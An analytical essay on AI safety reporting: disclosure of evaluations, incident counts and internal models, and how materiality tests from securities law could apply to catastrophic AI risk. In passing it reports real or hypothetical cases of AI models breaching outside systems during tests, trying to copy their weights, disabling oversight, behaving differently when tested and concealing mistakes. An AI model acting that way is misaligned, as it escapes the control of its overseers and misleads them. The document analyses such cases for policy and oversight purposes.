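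Finally, the reader needs to know what the developer planned to do with the result. A threshold fixed before the test prevents the company from moving the line once it has seen the score. The threshold may work in only one direction. Failing an easy written test is good evidence that a model can't guide real laboratory work, while passing it shows only that the developer needs to run harder tests. The developer should also name the result that would have led to a different decision. With these additions, the claim might read:

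> The model found every correct option on 70% of 400 virology questions (95% interval: 66–74%). Twenty virologists with internet access averaged 55% (48–62%). Testers spent six weeks drawing out the model's abilities, using a version with search tools and no safety refusals. Before testing, the developer told a government institute that a score below 50% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. The score was higher, so the developer ran a trial with novices and kept its biological filters on. It would have delayed the release if novices using the model had matched trained virologists.

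A reader may still doubt that a written test predicts skill in the lab, but the developer has given enough detail for experts to debate this. Little of that detail seems dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, puts analysis methods, main findings, public benchmark results and study limitations in the public tier of its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, though it allows the tier to change depending on the results.

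### A count of 141,006 runs

Readers need the same kind of context for incident figures. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had breached real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, sent the company questions in August. After receiving its reply, Casar (2026) complained in a letter of 2 September that the company had not fully explained what period, models and types of test its review of 141,006 test runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

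Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. But if only 3,000 of those runs gave a model any route to the internet, the rate among runs where a breach was possible would be one in 1,000. If most of those 3,000 runs used older and weaker models, the rate for the newest model could be higher still. Even if the total is accurate, a reader can't use it to estimate the chance of another breach without this breakdown.

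How Anthropic found the incidents also matters. According to Casar's account of the reply, the earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review, by the same account, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A low count from a company that has only just started looking is weak evidence that incidents are rare.

Casar also questioned Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". He replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs, and that Anthropic had described follow-up experiments but said very little about their results. Casar was pressing for disclosure, and his letter is a critic's summary of Anthropic's answer. The company had also agreed to work with METR on an independent review. It may have good reasons to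 withhold complete logs, but it is hard to see how a table of dates, model names and test types would help an attacker.

### Risk reports or safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Stelling and colleagues explain that for frontier AI, the argument is usually that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm anyway, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

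*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. By Redwood's definition, a risk report gathers all the significant evidence about risk, whether it suggests danger or safety. This includes incidents, broken commitments, employees' opinions and places where the evidence is too thin to rule out a danger. The report need not state a level of risk. Anthropic's reports are a hybrid of risk report and safety case, since they give ratings and, on sabotage, build an argument for safety from numbered claims.

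The case for risk reports has four premises:

1. Companies probably won't write serious safety cases that deal with the worst risks from powerful models, so most of the useful information will be in the underlying evidence.
2. Researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will think less clearly about whether it is. The company would probably go ahead even without a good case, so it will want the document to make it look good.
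3. Informed people disagree widely about the risks of powerful AI. Evidence that they can each weigh is more useful to them than one side's argument.
4. Companies' safety policies are weak and vague, so a report on whether a company followed its policy would not be enough either.

The scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks support the fourth premise. The second premise is a plausible guess about psychology and incentives, and Redwood Research offers no experiment to support it. Redwood concedes that a company could pressure its staff to play down problems in a risk report.

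The best argument for safety cases is that they put the burden of proof on the developer. A company that has run very few tests for sabotage can truthfully write in a risk report that it has no compelling evidence of danger, and many readers will take this as permission to continue. If it had to write a safety case instead, it couldn't show that the model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. A company that avoids looking for problems is therefore better off writing a risk report. Safety cases also make reasoning easier to follow. McCaslin and colleagues praise them for connecting each essential piece of evidence to a claim, and the claims to a conclusion, so a critic can point to the link that fails.

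Redwood agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but says they will respond to the demand with bad safety cases, and that the objection "this case was poorly done" won't persuade anyone to take strong action. It suggests that a developer might include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise, and should say openly when it can no longer argue convincingly that its models are safe.

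The burden-of-proof argument would be very strong if a regulator could block a release, because a failed safety case would then have consequences. SB 53 gives no Californian official that power, so for now a company with a poor safety case risks little beyond embarrassment, and Redwood's argument is stronger. The emergency shutdown powers proposed in California could change this. In the meantime, a risk report can answer much of the objection if the developer lists every serious danger it cannot rule out and says whether it investigated each one.

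### Models used only inside the company

A system card usually appears when a model is released, which may be months after employees start using it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, as Delaney and colleagues point out. Internal models may have access to training systems, security controls and the code for their successors, and employees sometimes use versions without the usual safety filters. Kwon and Casper warn in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that regulators have no reliable independent way to find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them.

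Two proposals set out what developers should disclose about these models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define an internal model by its work. A model counts if it does privileged tasks such as AI research, producing training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can use it too. A company therefore couldn't take a model off the list just by releasing it. The paper has a table of questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, and gives priority to four:

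- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- which safeguards apply to internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what method

The share of changes that experts review would give readers a number to follow over time, but companies would need a common definition of a "change". Otherwise a developer could count thousands of trivial edits and report that experts review 95% of changes, even if a model makes the most important ones unsupervised.

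Delaney and colleagues propose something closer to a safety case, in which a developer would argue why its internal use of a model is safe each time it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier one. The argument would cover the means, motive and opportunity of both a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses one. For a misbehaving model, evidence about means includes tests of its coding and research ability. Evidence about motive includes logs of past misbehaviour and "honeypot" tests, which give the model a staged chance to do something forbidden. Evidence about opportunity covers the model's permissions and how it is monitored. Serious harm requires all three, so a reader can see which one the developer is relying on to keep the risk down. The material on employees would go to regulators in confidence, since it could help a malicious insider.

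Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. He wrote that the company's reply addressed neither question. Anthropic's policy extends its risk reports to some internal models, including any that carry out large-scale, fully autonomous research. For others, the company decides whether the risks significantly exceed those it has already reported. Charnock and colleagues would require a report every 90 days, or sooner if the use of internal models changed significantly, so a developer could not delay reporting by deciding that nothing important had happened.

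Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure has drawbacks. Competitors who learn that a company has moved computing power to internal research may speed up their own, and details of monitoring could help a model evade it. Companies may also examine themselves less closely if they have to publish what they find. To deal with most of these problems, Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

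Outsiders would still struggle to verify what a company wrote about systems that only its employees can see. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. This may be too optimistic, because SB 53's fines are so small. Giving outsiders direct access is a better safeguard, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each already let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment.

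## Materiality: the test for what must be reported

A developer that met every STREAM criterion and answered every question about its internal models would still have thousands of unreported test results, logs and staff opinions. *Materiality* is the test for which of these it must report. A fact is material if leaving it out could change a decision by the report's intended reader. Securities lawyers and accountants have used the idea for decades, and much of their disagreement is about who that reader is and how likely the omission must be to change the decision.

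### Three Supreme Court cases

US securities rules forbid companies from misleading shareholders about "material" facts. The standard definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and had five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of the whole firm to National. A shareholder, Northway, sued because the document sent to shareholders before the vote omitted several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

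An appeals court had sided with Northway, ruling that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court found this bar too low. It held that an omitted fact is material only if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder *would* have considered it important when voting. In other words, the fact must be likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. Northway didn't have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote.

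The justices worried that under the lower standard, managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A 300-page system card can do the same to its readers.

The "total mix" means that a fact's materiality depends on what readers already know. The voting document had disclosed National's 34% stake and its five directors, so the Court would not say that the missing chairmanship was obviously material. But if the companies had left out the stake and the directors, the document would have been misleading, even if nobody could say for certain that National controlled TSC. Similarly, a developer should report strong evidence that its model may have crossed a danger threshold, even while its staff still disagree about whether it has. The materiality of a test result also depends on what else has been published, so a tenth test adds little if it agrees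 with the nine already published, but may be the most material result in the document if it contradicts them.

The case also included a dispute about numbers, like those over benchmark scores. The document mentioned a "substantial premium" for TSC's shareholders, and at the market prices it listed, owners of common stock appeared to gain 22%. But the bank advising on the deal had valued part of the payment at about $3.50 a unit instead of the market's $5.25, which reduced the gain to 2%. The companies replied that share prices from before the market reacted to the deal gave a gain of 14%. The Court left the matter for trial. OpenAI's o3 likewise had two scores on one virology test, depending on the answer format, and the assumption behind such a figure may be as material as the figure itself.

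Many facts about AI concern events that may never happen. The Supreme Court considered how to judge the materiality of such events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic Incorporated had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it had been in contact with a buyer since 1976. When it agreed to the merger in December 1978, shareholders who had already sold their shares sued. The Court adopted the *TSC* test for the general rule against securities fraud and held that the materiality of merger talks depends on how likely the deal is to go through and how significant it is to the company, judged on the facts of each case. The Court called for balancing these two factors and did not prescribe multiplying them, but multiplication shows why an unlikely event can be more material than a likely one. A 10% chance of a deal that would raise a firm's value by 50% is worth 5%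 of that value, while a 90% chance of a contract worth 1% of the firm's value is worth 0.9%.

Basic wanted a clear line, under which talks would become material only once the parties had agreed in principle on price and structure. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected all three arguments for it, and AI developers could make each of them today:

- Early talks may collapse, so news of them could mislead investors. The Court replied that investors can understand uncertainty. A developer can likewise publish a preliminary result and label it preliminary.
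- Talks need secrecy. That may bear on whether and when a company has to speak, but not on whether the information matters to investors. A detail about a weapon can be material and still be too dangerous to publish, so a developer should make those two judgments separately.
- A clear line is easier to follow. The Court thought this mostly served the comfort of managers, and that any single decisive fact would catch too much or too little.

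It also rejected a lower court's view that denying a fact makes the fact material. A false statement breaks the rule only if it concerns something significant, so a wrong release date in a system card would rarely be a violation.

The third case, *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), is the closest to AI testing because it concerned a small number of alarming reports. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that some users blamed for the loss of their sense of smell. The company allegedly knew, among other things, of lawsuits involving nine plaintiffs and of findings that two researchers had presented at a national medical conference, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011). Matrixx still forecast growth of 50% and later 80%, according to the trade publication HBW Insight (2011). The trial court dismissed the investors' case, requiring an allegation that Matrixx knew of a "definitive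 and statistically significant link" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders*).

The Supreme Court disagreed, 9–0. It held that investors can state a claim for fraud over a drug company's failure to disclose reports of harm, even if the reports do not show a statistically significant number of cases, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. The ruling let the lawsuit continue but did not establish that Zicam harmed anyone or that Matrixx had committed fraud.

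The justices reasoned that doctors and regulators often act on evidence other than statistically significant data, so reasonable investors sometimes would too, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* explains. Complaints are material only if there is "something more" than the existence of reports, and that can come from the reports' source, content and context. In this case the context included a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* quotes the Court's finding that the company had run no such studies.

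Suppose a new model tries to copy its own weights to an outside server in two of 500 test runs, while its predecessor never did so in 500. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.5, so chance could easily explain the difference. A safety researcher would still want to know, because two logged attempts show that the model sometimes does it. A developer could reasonably leave out an anonymous claim to have seen it once, with no log. *Matrixx* is also a reason to be cautious about writing "we have no evidence that the model does this" when nobody has looked.

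The fraud rules in these cases, though, do not require a company to disclose everything material, only enough to keep its other statements from misleading people. Justice Sotomayor wrote that companies can control what they have to disclose by controlling what they say to the market, as HBW Insight reports. A developer that says little about safety therefore has little to correct. A materiality test can improve a safety report only if something else requires the developer to write one.

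### Material to investors, to the public, or to both

The reasonable person in these cases is an investor. *Financial materiality* depends on how a fact bears on the decisions of investors and lenders. It is also the basis of IFRS S1, an international standard for sustainability reporting, under which information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions that investors, lenders and other creditors make based on the company's reports. The word "obscuring" matters because a company can hide a fact in a long document without omitting it. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, describe the standard's four headings as governance, strategy, risk management and metrics, and think AI risks would fit under them fairly naturally.

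Under *impact materiality*, whether a fact is material depends on what it shows about the company's effects on people, society and the environment. Many companies use the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) standards for sustainability reports. These standards have each company identify its most significant impacts on the economy, the environment and people, including their human rights. An impact can be material even if it never costs the company anything.

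The European Sustainability Reporting Standards, which EU law imposes on some large companies, combine the tests for financial and impact materiality in *double materiality*. A matter is material if it passes either test, so a company can't leave out a serious harm because investors don't care about it, or a financial risk because it wouldn't hurt anyone outside the company.

A hypothetical developer with $40 billion in annual revenue discovers that its chatbot's self-harm filter fails in one language, whose speakers bring in $4 million a year, or 0.01% of revenue. Several hundred vulnerable users have received dangerous advice. Under GRI's test, this is clearly material. Under IFRS S1, it may not be, if the company can fix the filter cheaply and expects no lawsuits or loss of reputation. If the same developer learns that it may lose a discount from its main cloud provider, that will matter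 a great deal to its investors but not to the users at risk.

Harm to users can become a cost to shareholders once courts take claims about it seriously. Strauss and colleagues recount that in May 2025 a US court let a wrongful-death case proceed against Character.AI and Google over a teenager's suicide, which a chatbot had allegedly encouraged. But the harm comes before the legal action, and a report written only for investors may not mention it until that action begins.

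California's SB 53 forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, so a court would have to decide to whom the falsehood must matter. The wording of the securities cases is useful, but the reasonable investor is an odd standard for a law meant to protect the public. Under a better test, a fact would be material if a reasonable person who has to act on the developer's account of the risk, such as a legislator or a hospital buying the model, would probably consider it important in deciding what to do. GRI's focus on impacts helps identify whose decisions should count, and the *TSC* test then excludes details that wouldn't affect those decisions.

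### Why a model below every threshold can still have material facts

A finding can be important without being material, though people often use "material" to mean "important". A new explanation of how a model does arithmetic may be important science but irrelevant to anyone deciding whether to deploy the model. The date of a test sounds trivial, but it is material if the developer substantially changed the model the following week.

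Materiality also differs from *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk a developer is willing to accept. A developer might accept a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious incident each year, while a hospital might accept only one in 100,000. If the developer omits the figure because it considers the risk acceptable, it also makes that decision for the hospital.

Capability thresholds cause the most confusion, because safety frameworks are built around them. They are meant for deciding when a developer should add safeguards, not when readers should pay attention. For example, a developer might add biological safeguards once a model scores 50% on a certain test. If its last model scored 10% and its new one scores 45%, the developer can truthfully write that the new model reached no threshold. But that statement hides the 35-point jump, which is probably the most useful fact in the document for a legislator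 wondering how soon to act.

Facts about safeguards and incidents can matter to readers even if they have nothing to do with a threshold. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its classifiers was a fault in its defences, and it changed what readers could conclude from the company's earlier rating. Readers will also trust a test score less, even one well below the threshold, if they know that the model recognised it was being tested and might have behaved differently elsewhere.

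A developer could reasonably object that without a fixed line, its staff will argue endlessly about what to publish, or publish everything to be safe. *Basic* allows a list of facts that every developer must report, but rules out treating everything else as immaterial. So a sensible rule would require a few results every time, including the distance from each threshold and the change since the last model, and leave the rest to judgment. Very unlikely disasters need further rules, because people are bad at weighing them case by case.

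### The proposal to use SEC filings

Strauss and colleagues argue that the US already has a system for reporting material facts and should use it for AI. Companies with publicly traded shares file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They also file Form 8-K to report significant events, normally within four business days. Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require an 8-K, while others require one only if the company judges them material.

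Their model is the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity, which added an item to each form. They would do the same for AI:

- **A new item in Form 8-K** would cover material AI incidents. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts service, an error that forces a company to compensate customers, and sudden loss of access to another firm's model.
- **A standing item in Form 10-K** would cover how the company uses AI, who on the board and in management is accountable, how it tests and monitors systems, and which outside suppliers it depends on. Machine-readable tags would let analysts compare companies.

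Whether a company had to file an 8-K would depend on the effect on its business. *Quality over Quantity* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal from the Social Science Research Council, explains that a model change or failure would need to have "a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance, or financial results". A jump in harmful outputs or successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) would lead the company to review whether it had something to report, but would not by itself require a report. The SEC would first issue guidance with examples of what counts, and would prosecute misleading claims.

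Existing filings seem to contain little about risk. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Of the 7,440 with enough text to classify, 66.6% were positive in tone, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral, and safety rarely came up. A small language model classified them, and a positive tone doesn't prove that a company left out a risk. But the largest technology companies hardly appear: Amazon filed 14, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet nine. Their near absence is a good argument for the 10-K item, which would require them to address AI risk every year.

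The evidence that the cybersecurity rule worked is weaker. Strauss and colleagues write that companies now disclose cyber incidents faster and more comparably, but they cite the 2023 rule itself, which was written before it could have any effect.

### Whether investors' reports would serve the public

The 8-K item would cover some incidents that SB 53 may not, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems without injuring anyone. If the break-in led to a lawsuit, lost customers or a halt in training, it could well be material to investors, who would then hear about it within days.

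The item would not cover near misses, however. Suppose monitoring stops a model that is trying to disable its own oversight, with no effect on the company's operations, customers or earnings. The company would probably have nothing to file, though researchers and legislators could learn more from that event than from a costly outage. Strauss and colleagues prefer business effects to "abstract capability" because courts and investors already understand them. That is an advantage for ordinary commercial failures, but for catastrophic risk it means waiting until some of the damage has happened.

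Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, while the people harmed may lose much more. A dangerous ability may even be good news for investors, since a model that finds software flaws faster than any human expert is a valuable product. Materiality also depends on the company's size, because *Basic* weighs an event against all of a company's activity. A failure that would be material for a small developer could be immaterial for Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, even if it did the same harm.

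Investors sometimes sue after disasters when a company has played down the danger. *Event-Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation* (2023) argues that the fall in the share price on the day of the disaster is almost never a reasonable measure of how much the company's earlier statements had inflated the price. If courts accepted that argument, companies that understated a small risk would often owe shareholders much less, and the threat of a lawsuit would deter them less.

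The SEC could fix this by making a short list of AI incidents trigger an 8-K automatically, as bankruptcy does. The public would then learn when a model escaped its developer's control, even if the escape didn't affect earnings. The SEC might struggle to defend such a rule, since its disclosure system is designed to inform investors. Litigation had already put parts of its 2024 climate rule on hold when Strauss and colleagues wrote.

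The proposed items would not apply to developers that stay private. In October 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, so they were subject to the SEC's anti-fraud rules but not to its regular reporting duties. By October 2026, as Zvi noted, Anthropic had filed for a public sale of its shares, and the proposed items would apply to it once it was a public company. They would apply to OpenAI only if it registered its shares.

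Strauss and colleagues blame the JOBS Act of 2012 for letting very large firms stay private. Previously, a company had to register once it had 500 shareholders of record. The Act raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy or high-income investors, and excluded employees paid in shares from the count. A fund that pools money from many investors can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind such funds, narrowing the exemption for employees, and capping the money a company can raise privately before it must register, perhaps at $1 billion over its lifetime.

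A cap at that level would catch any company spending billions on frontier models, except perhaps one financed by its founder or a foreign state. Congress would have to change the law to impose it. SB 53's duties don't depend on ownership, so a large developer that stays private would still have to publish in California, even though it would have nothing to file under the proposed SEC items.

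## Materiality when the harm is catastrophic and unlikely

In *Basic v. Levinson* the Supreme Court told companies to weigh an event's probability against its magnitude. That works for a merger, because bankers can price the deal, its chances are rarely tiny, and the shareholders who read the disclosure bear the loss if it collapses. A pandemic started with an AI model's help differs in all these respects. Shareholders would bear a small part of the loss, experts' estimates of the probability can differ a hundredfold or more, and past incidents are a poor guide to how bad the worst one would be. A developer that multiplies its best guess of the probability by a typical loss will usually underestimate the expected loss.

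### What shareholders can lose

An imaginary developer worth $1 trillion has a 20% chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $5 billion, so the expected cost to shareholders is $1 billion. There is also a 1-in-10,000 chance that its model will help someone kill a million people. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, and one ten-thousandth of that is again $1 billion.

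The lawsuit and the disaster have the same expected cost, but different people bear it. Shareholders can't lose more than the company's $1 trillion value, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster has an expected cost to them of at most $100 million. An accountant thinking only of shareholders would rank the lawsuit ten times higher. If the disaster might kill 100 million people instead of one million, its expected cost to society rises to $100 billion, but its expected cost to shareholders is still at most $100 million.

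Many large shareholders are pension and index funds, which also own much of the rest of the economy and would lose heavily in a pandemic. So they have good reason to want more disclosure than the developer's own share price would justify. But IFRS S1 ties materiality to the reporting company's prospects, which means the funds' losses elsewhere don't count.

### When the probability is itself uncertain

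Suppose the developer's staff are 90% confident that the chance of a million deaths is one in a million, and 10% confident that it is one in a thousand. Then they find evidence that raises the 10% to 20%. Expected deaths below are the confidence times the chance times a million.

| Chance of the disaster | Confidence at first | Expected deaths | Confidence later | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
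| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.9 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 20% | 200 |
| Total | 100% | 100.9 | 100% | 200.8 |

Over 99% of the expected deaths come from the estimate that the staff think is probably wrong. If the developer publishes only its best guess, readers will calculate one expected death instead of 101. After the discovery, the staff can still honestly write that their best guess hasn't changed, even though the expected harm has doubled.

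This doesn't take strong evidence. The odds on the higher estimate go from 1:9 to 1:4, so by Bayes' rule the evidence need only be 2.25 times as likely if the higher estimate is right as if the lower one is. A strange log or a filter that failed without anyone noticing could be enough.

Real estimates can be just as spread out. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's August 2026 figures for a catastrophe from a novel biological weapon. The company put the chance that a given group attempts one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or lets it escape, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group. For ten such groups, the range would be about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the overall estimates Zvi reports.

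A reader who gives equal weight to the two ends of that range gets an average of about 1 in 100, almost all of it from the high end. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 1,000, ten times lower. Both are defensible ways of finding "the middle", so a developer that publishes a single number should also publish the range and how it averaged. (Zvi thinks even 1 in 50 is too low to be the top.)

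A developer that trusts its tests less than before can also have something material to report, even if it has found nothing bad. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, than in earlier ones. Anthropic's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A flat score on such a test does less to rule out the pessimistic estimate, which accounts for most of the expected harm.

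Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in the same report for a similar reason. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but moved to "low" because it was less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. That was a sensible reason, but as Zvi points out, the terms have no strict definition, so a reader can't tell whether the risk went up by half or a hundredfold.

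### When a few events do most of the harm

Most car crashes do roughly similar amounts of damage, so an insurer can estimate the average well from a few hundred of them. But a few enormous wars account for much of the harm done by all wars, and the same is true of epidemics. Statisticians call a distribution like this *heavy-tailed*. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event is more than *k* times the minimum size is *k*^(−*a*). The smaller the exponent *a*, the more common very large events are.

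With an exponent of 1.2, the chance that an event is more than 1,000 times the minimum is 1,000^(−1.2) = 10^(−3.6), or about 1 in 4,000.

To find how much of the expected harm these events carry, take the minimum size as 1. The probability density at size *x* is then *a* · *x*^(−*a*−1). Multiplying this by *x* and integrating from *k* upwards gives the contribution of all events larger than *k*:

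∫ *x* · *a* · *x*^(−*a*−1) d*x* = [*a* / (*a* − 1)] · *k*^(1−*a*)

Setting *k* to 1 gives the expected harm from all events, *a* / (*a* − 1), which is 6 here. The large events' share of this total is *k*^(1−*a*), which is 1,000^(−0.2) = 10^(−0.6), or about 0.25. The largest 1 in 4,000 events thus account for about a quarter of the expected harm. By the same formulas, the largest 1 in 64 account for half. A risk is *tail-weighted* when most of its expected harm comes from rare, extreme outcomes, and this one is close to the borderline.

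If the smallest incident a developer counts costs $1 million, the events in question cost over $1 billion, SB 53's threshold for property damage. A developer that has recorded 100 incidents has a 97.5% chance of never having seen an event that large. If it hasn't, its average loss will look reassuring and will be accurate for the incidents so far.

Nobody knows the right exponent for AI incidents, or whether they follow a Pareto distribution at all. With an exponent of 2, only one event in a million would exceed 1,000 times the minimum, and such events would account for only 0.1% of the harm. Damage also has an upper limit in practice. If no event can exceed a million times the minimum, the share of harm from these large events in the original example falls from a quarter to about a fifth. But a run of 100 incidents with none over 1,000 times the minimum is almost as likely with an exponent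 of 1.2 as with an exponent of 2, so a developer can learn very little about the exponent from such a record.

### Existing rules on unlikely disasters

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, with its limits of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of damage, covers only a "foreseeable and material risk". Under the California Legislature's wording, the model must also do one of the following:

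- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These limits concern only the size and type of the incident. The act doesn't define "material" or set a minimum probability. One lawyer could argue that a one-in-a-million risk is too remote to be material, and another that a million possible deaths make it material anyway. The legislature's findings give the second argument some support, since they call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". SB 53's ban on misleading statements about danger covers only catastrophic risk, so a developer might escape it by persuading a court that the risk was too small to be material.

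The definition has other gaps. It applies to single incidents, so a model that contributed to 40 deaths a week in separate incidents would never reach the limit, despite more than 2,000 deaths in a year. The act also excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives it too.

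IFRS S1 deals with probability more directly. A company judging whether a possible future event is material must consider the full range of outcomes and their likelihood, including unlikely outcomes with high impact, both individually and in combination. The standard's example is a company with several unlikely threats to its supply chain, none material alone, whose combined risk of disruption is worth reporting. An AI developer with ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance, has a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. But the standard still counts only the impact on the company's own finances.

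The European Sustainability Reporting Standards don't have that limit. Under the version the EU adopted in 2023, companies judge a potential harm to people or the environment by its severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how grave and widespread the harm is and how hard it would be to put right. For a potential harm to human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood. Mass death is about as severe as a violation of the right to life can be, so a company couldn't leave it out of a report just because it was unlikely. But the rule is meant for whole topics, such as forced labour at suppliers, and gives little help in choosing among hundreds of test results on one topic.

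The Integrated Reporting Framework, a voluntary guide to concise company reports, comes closest to a rule for disasters. Under it, a company should ordinarily report its approach to any real risk that could have extreme consequences and is fundamental to its ability to keep creating value, even if the probability is quite small. A developer following this advice would have to discuss biological weapons, but it could describe its approach in a paragraph without giving evidence that the approach works.

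### Four possible tests

To decide which facts about an extreme risk to publish, a developer could still multiply probability by magnitude but use better inputs. Under this *expected-harm test*, it would count harm to everyone, average all the estimates its staff take seriously, and publish a fact if leaving it out would change the result by more than a fixed amount, such as $1 billion. This deals with the limit on shareholders' losses and with uncertain probabilities, and it allows comparisons between, say, a cyber risk and a biological one. But the developer supplies the numbers, and when reasonable estimates differ by a factor of 400, as Anthropic's do, a company that wants to omit a fact can usually find a respectable estimate that justifies leaving it out.

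The European rule suggests a *severity-first test*, under which a developer would publish a fact if it concerned a catastrophic harm and there was a credible way for that harm to happen. Nobody would have to estimate a probability, which removes the easiest way to cheat. The test works well for choosing which subjects to cover, but poorly for choosing which facts to publish about them. A virology score that has just doubled would pass, but so would the fifth repeat of a test that gave the same result every time, because both concern a harm that could kill millions.

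Under a *tail test*, a developer would publish any fact that changed the estimated chance of an extreme outcome by, for example, 50% or more in either direction. It would not have to publish the repeated virology test, but it would probably have to publish the doubled score. The developer would also need to publish a starting estimate, because otherwise it would never have to report a huge risk that stayed the same. The threshold would have to apply to the total change since the last report, because ten discoveries that each raised the chance by 20%, and so fell below the threshold, would together raise it about sixfold.

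The last candidate, a *researcher test*, adapts the securities cases. A fact would be material if a competent safety researcher outside the company would probably consider it important in judging the risk. The test requires no numbers and can cover things nobody thought to measure, such as an agent that has started hiding its mistakes. But researchers are interested in many things that have no bearing on risk, and they disagree about which things do. The company's staff would usually have to guess what an outsider would think, and they may share the assumptions that an outsider would question.

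A developer would do best to combine these approaches, using severity to choose the subjects and the tail test to choose the facts within each. If nobody can quantify a change, it should use the researcher test instead. Expected harm is most useful afterwards, for deciding which material facts to put first.

### Would everything become material?

Company lawyers will object that any fact looks important if it bears even slightly on the chance of a million deaths. Developers would then publish every log to be safe, and readers would get the flood of trivial information that worried the Supreme Court in *TSC*.

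This would be a fair criticism of the severity-first test on its own. Under the tail test, however, most facts about even a terrible harm are immaterial because they barely change the estimate. For example, the staff gave a 10% probability to the estimate that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. A test result that is 1.1 times as likely under that estimate as under the lower one raises the 10% to 10.9%, and expected deaths from 101 to 110. With a 50% limit, the developer can leave that result out. It must publish a result that is 2.25 times as likely, because it would double the expected deaths.

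The expected-harm test also excludes far-fetched scenarios. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all eight billion people alive would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The expected loss would reach $1 billion only if the probability were at least 1 in 80 million, so a less likely scenario would fail the test however severe it was. A philosopher who also counted the people who would then never be born would put the loss far higher, and might reject that cut-off.

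OpenAI already does some sorting of this kind. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six cases from the previous six months. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that any employee can flag a case. Investigators then consider what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. The first cases included models that concealed mistakes and models that uploaded files to the internet to create citations. Neither behaviour would have much expected harm by itself, but a safety researcher would want to know about both.

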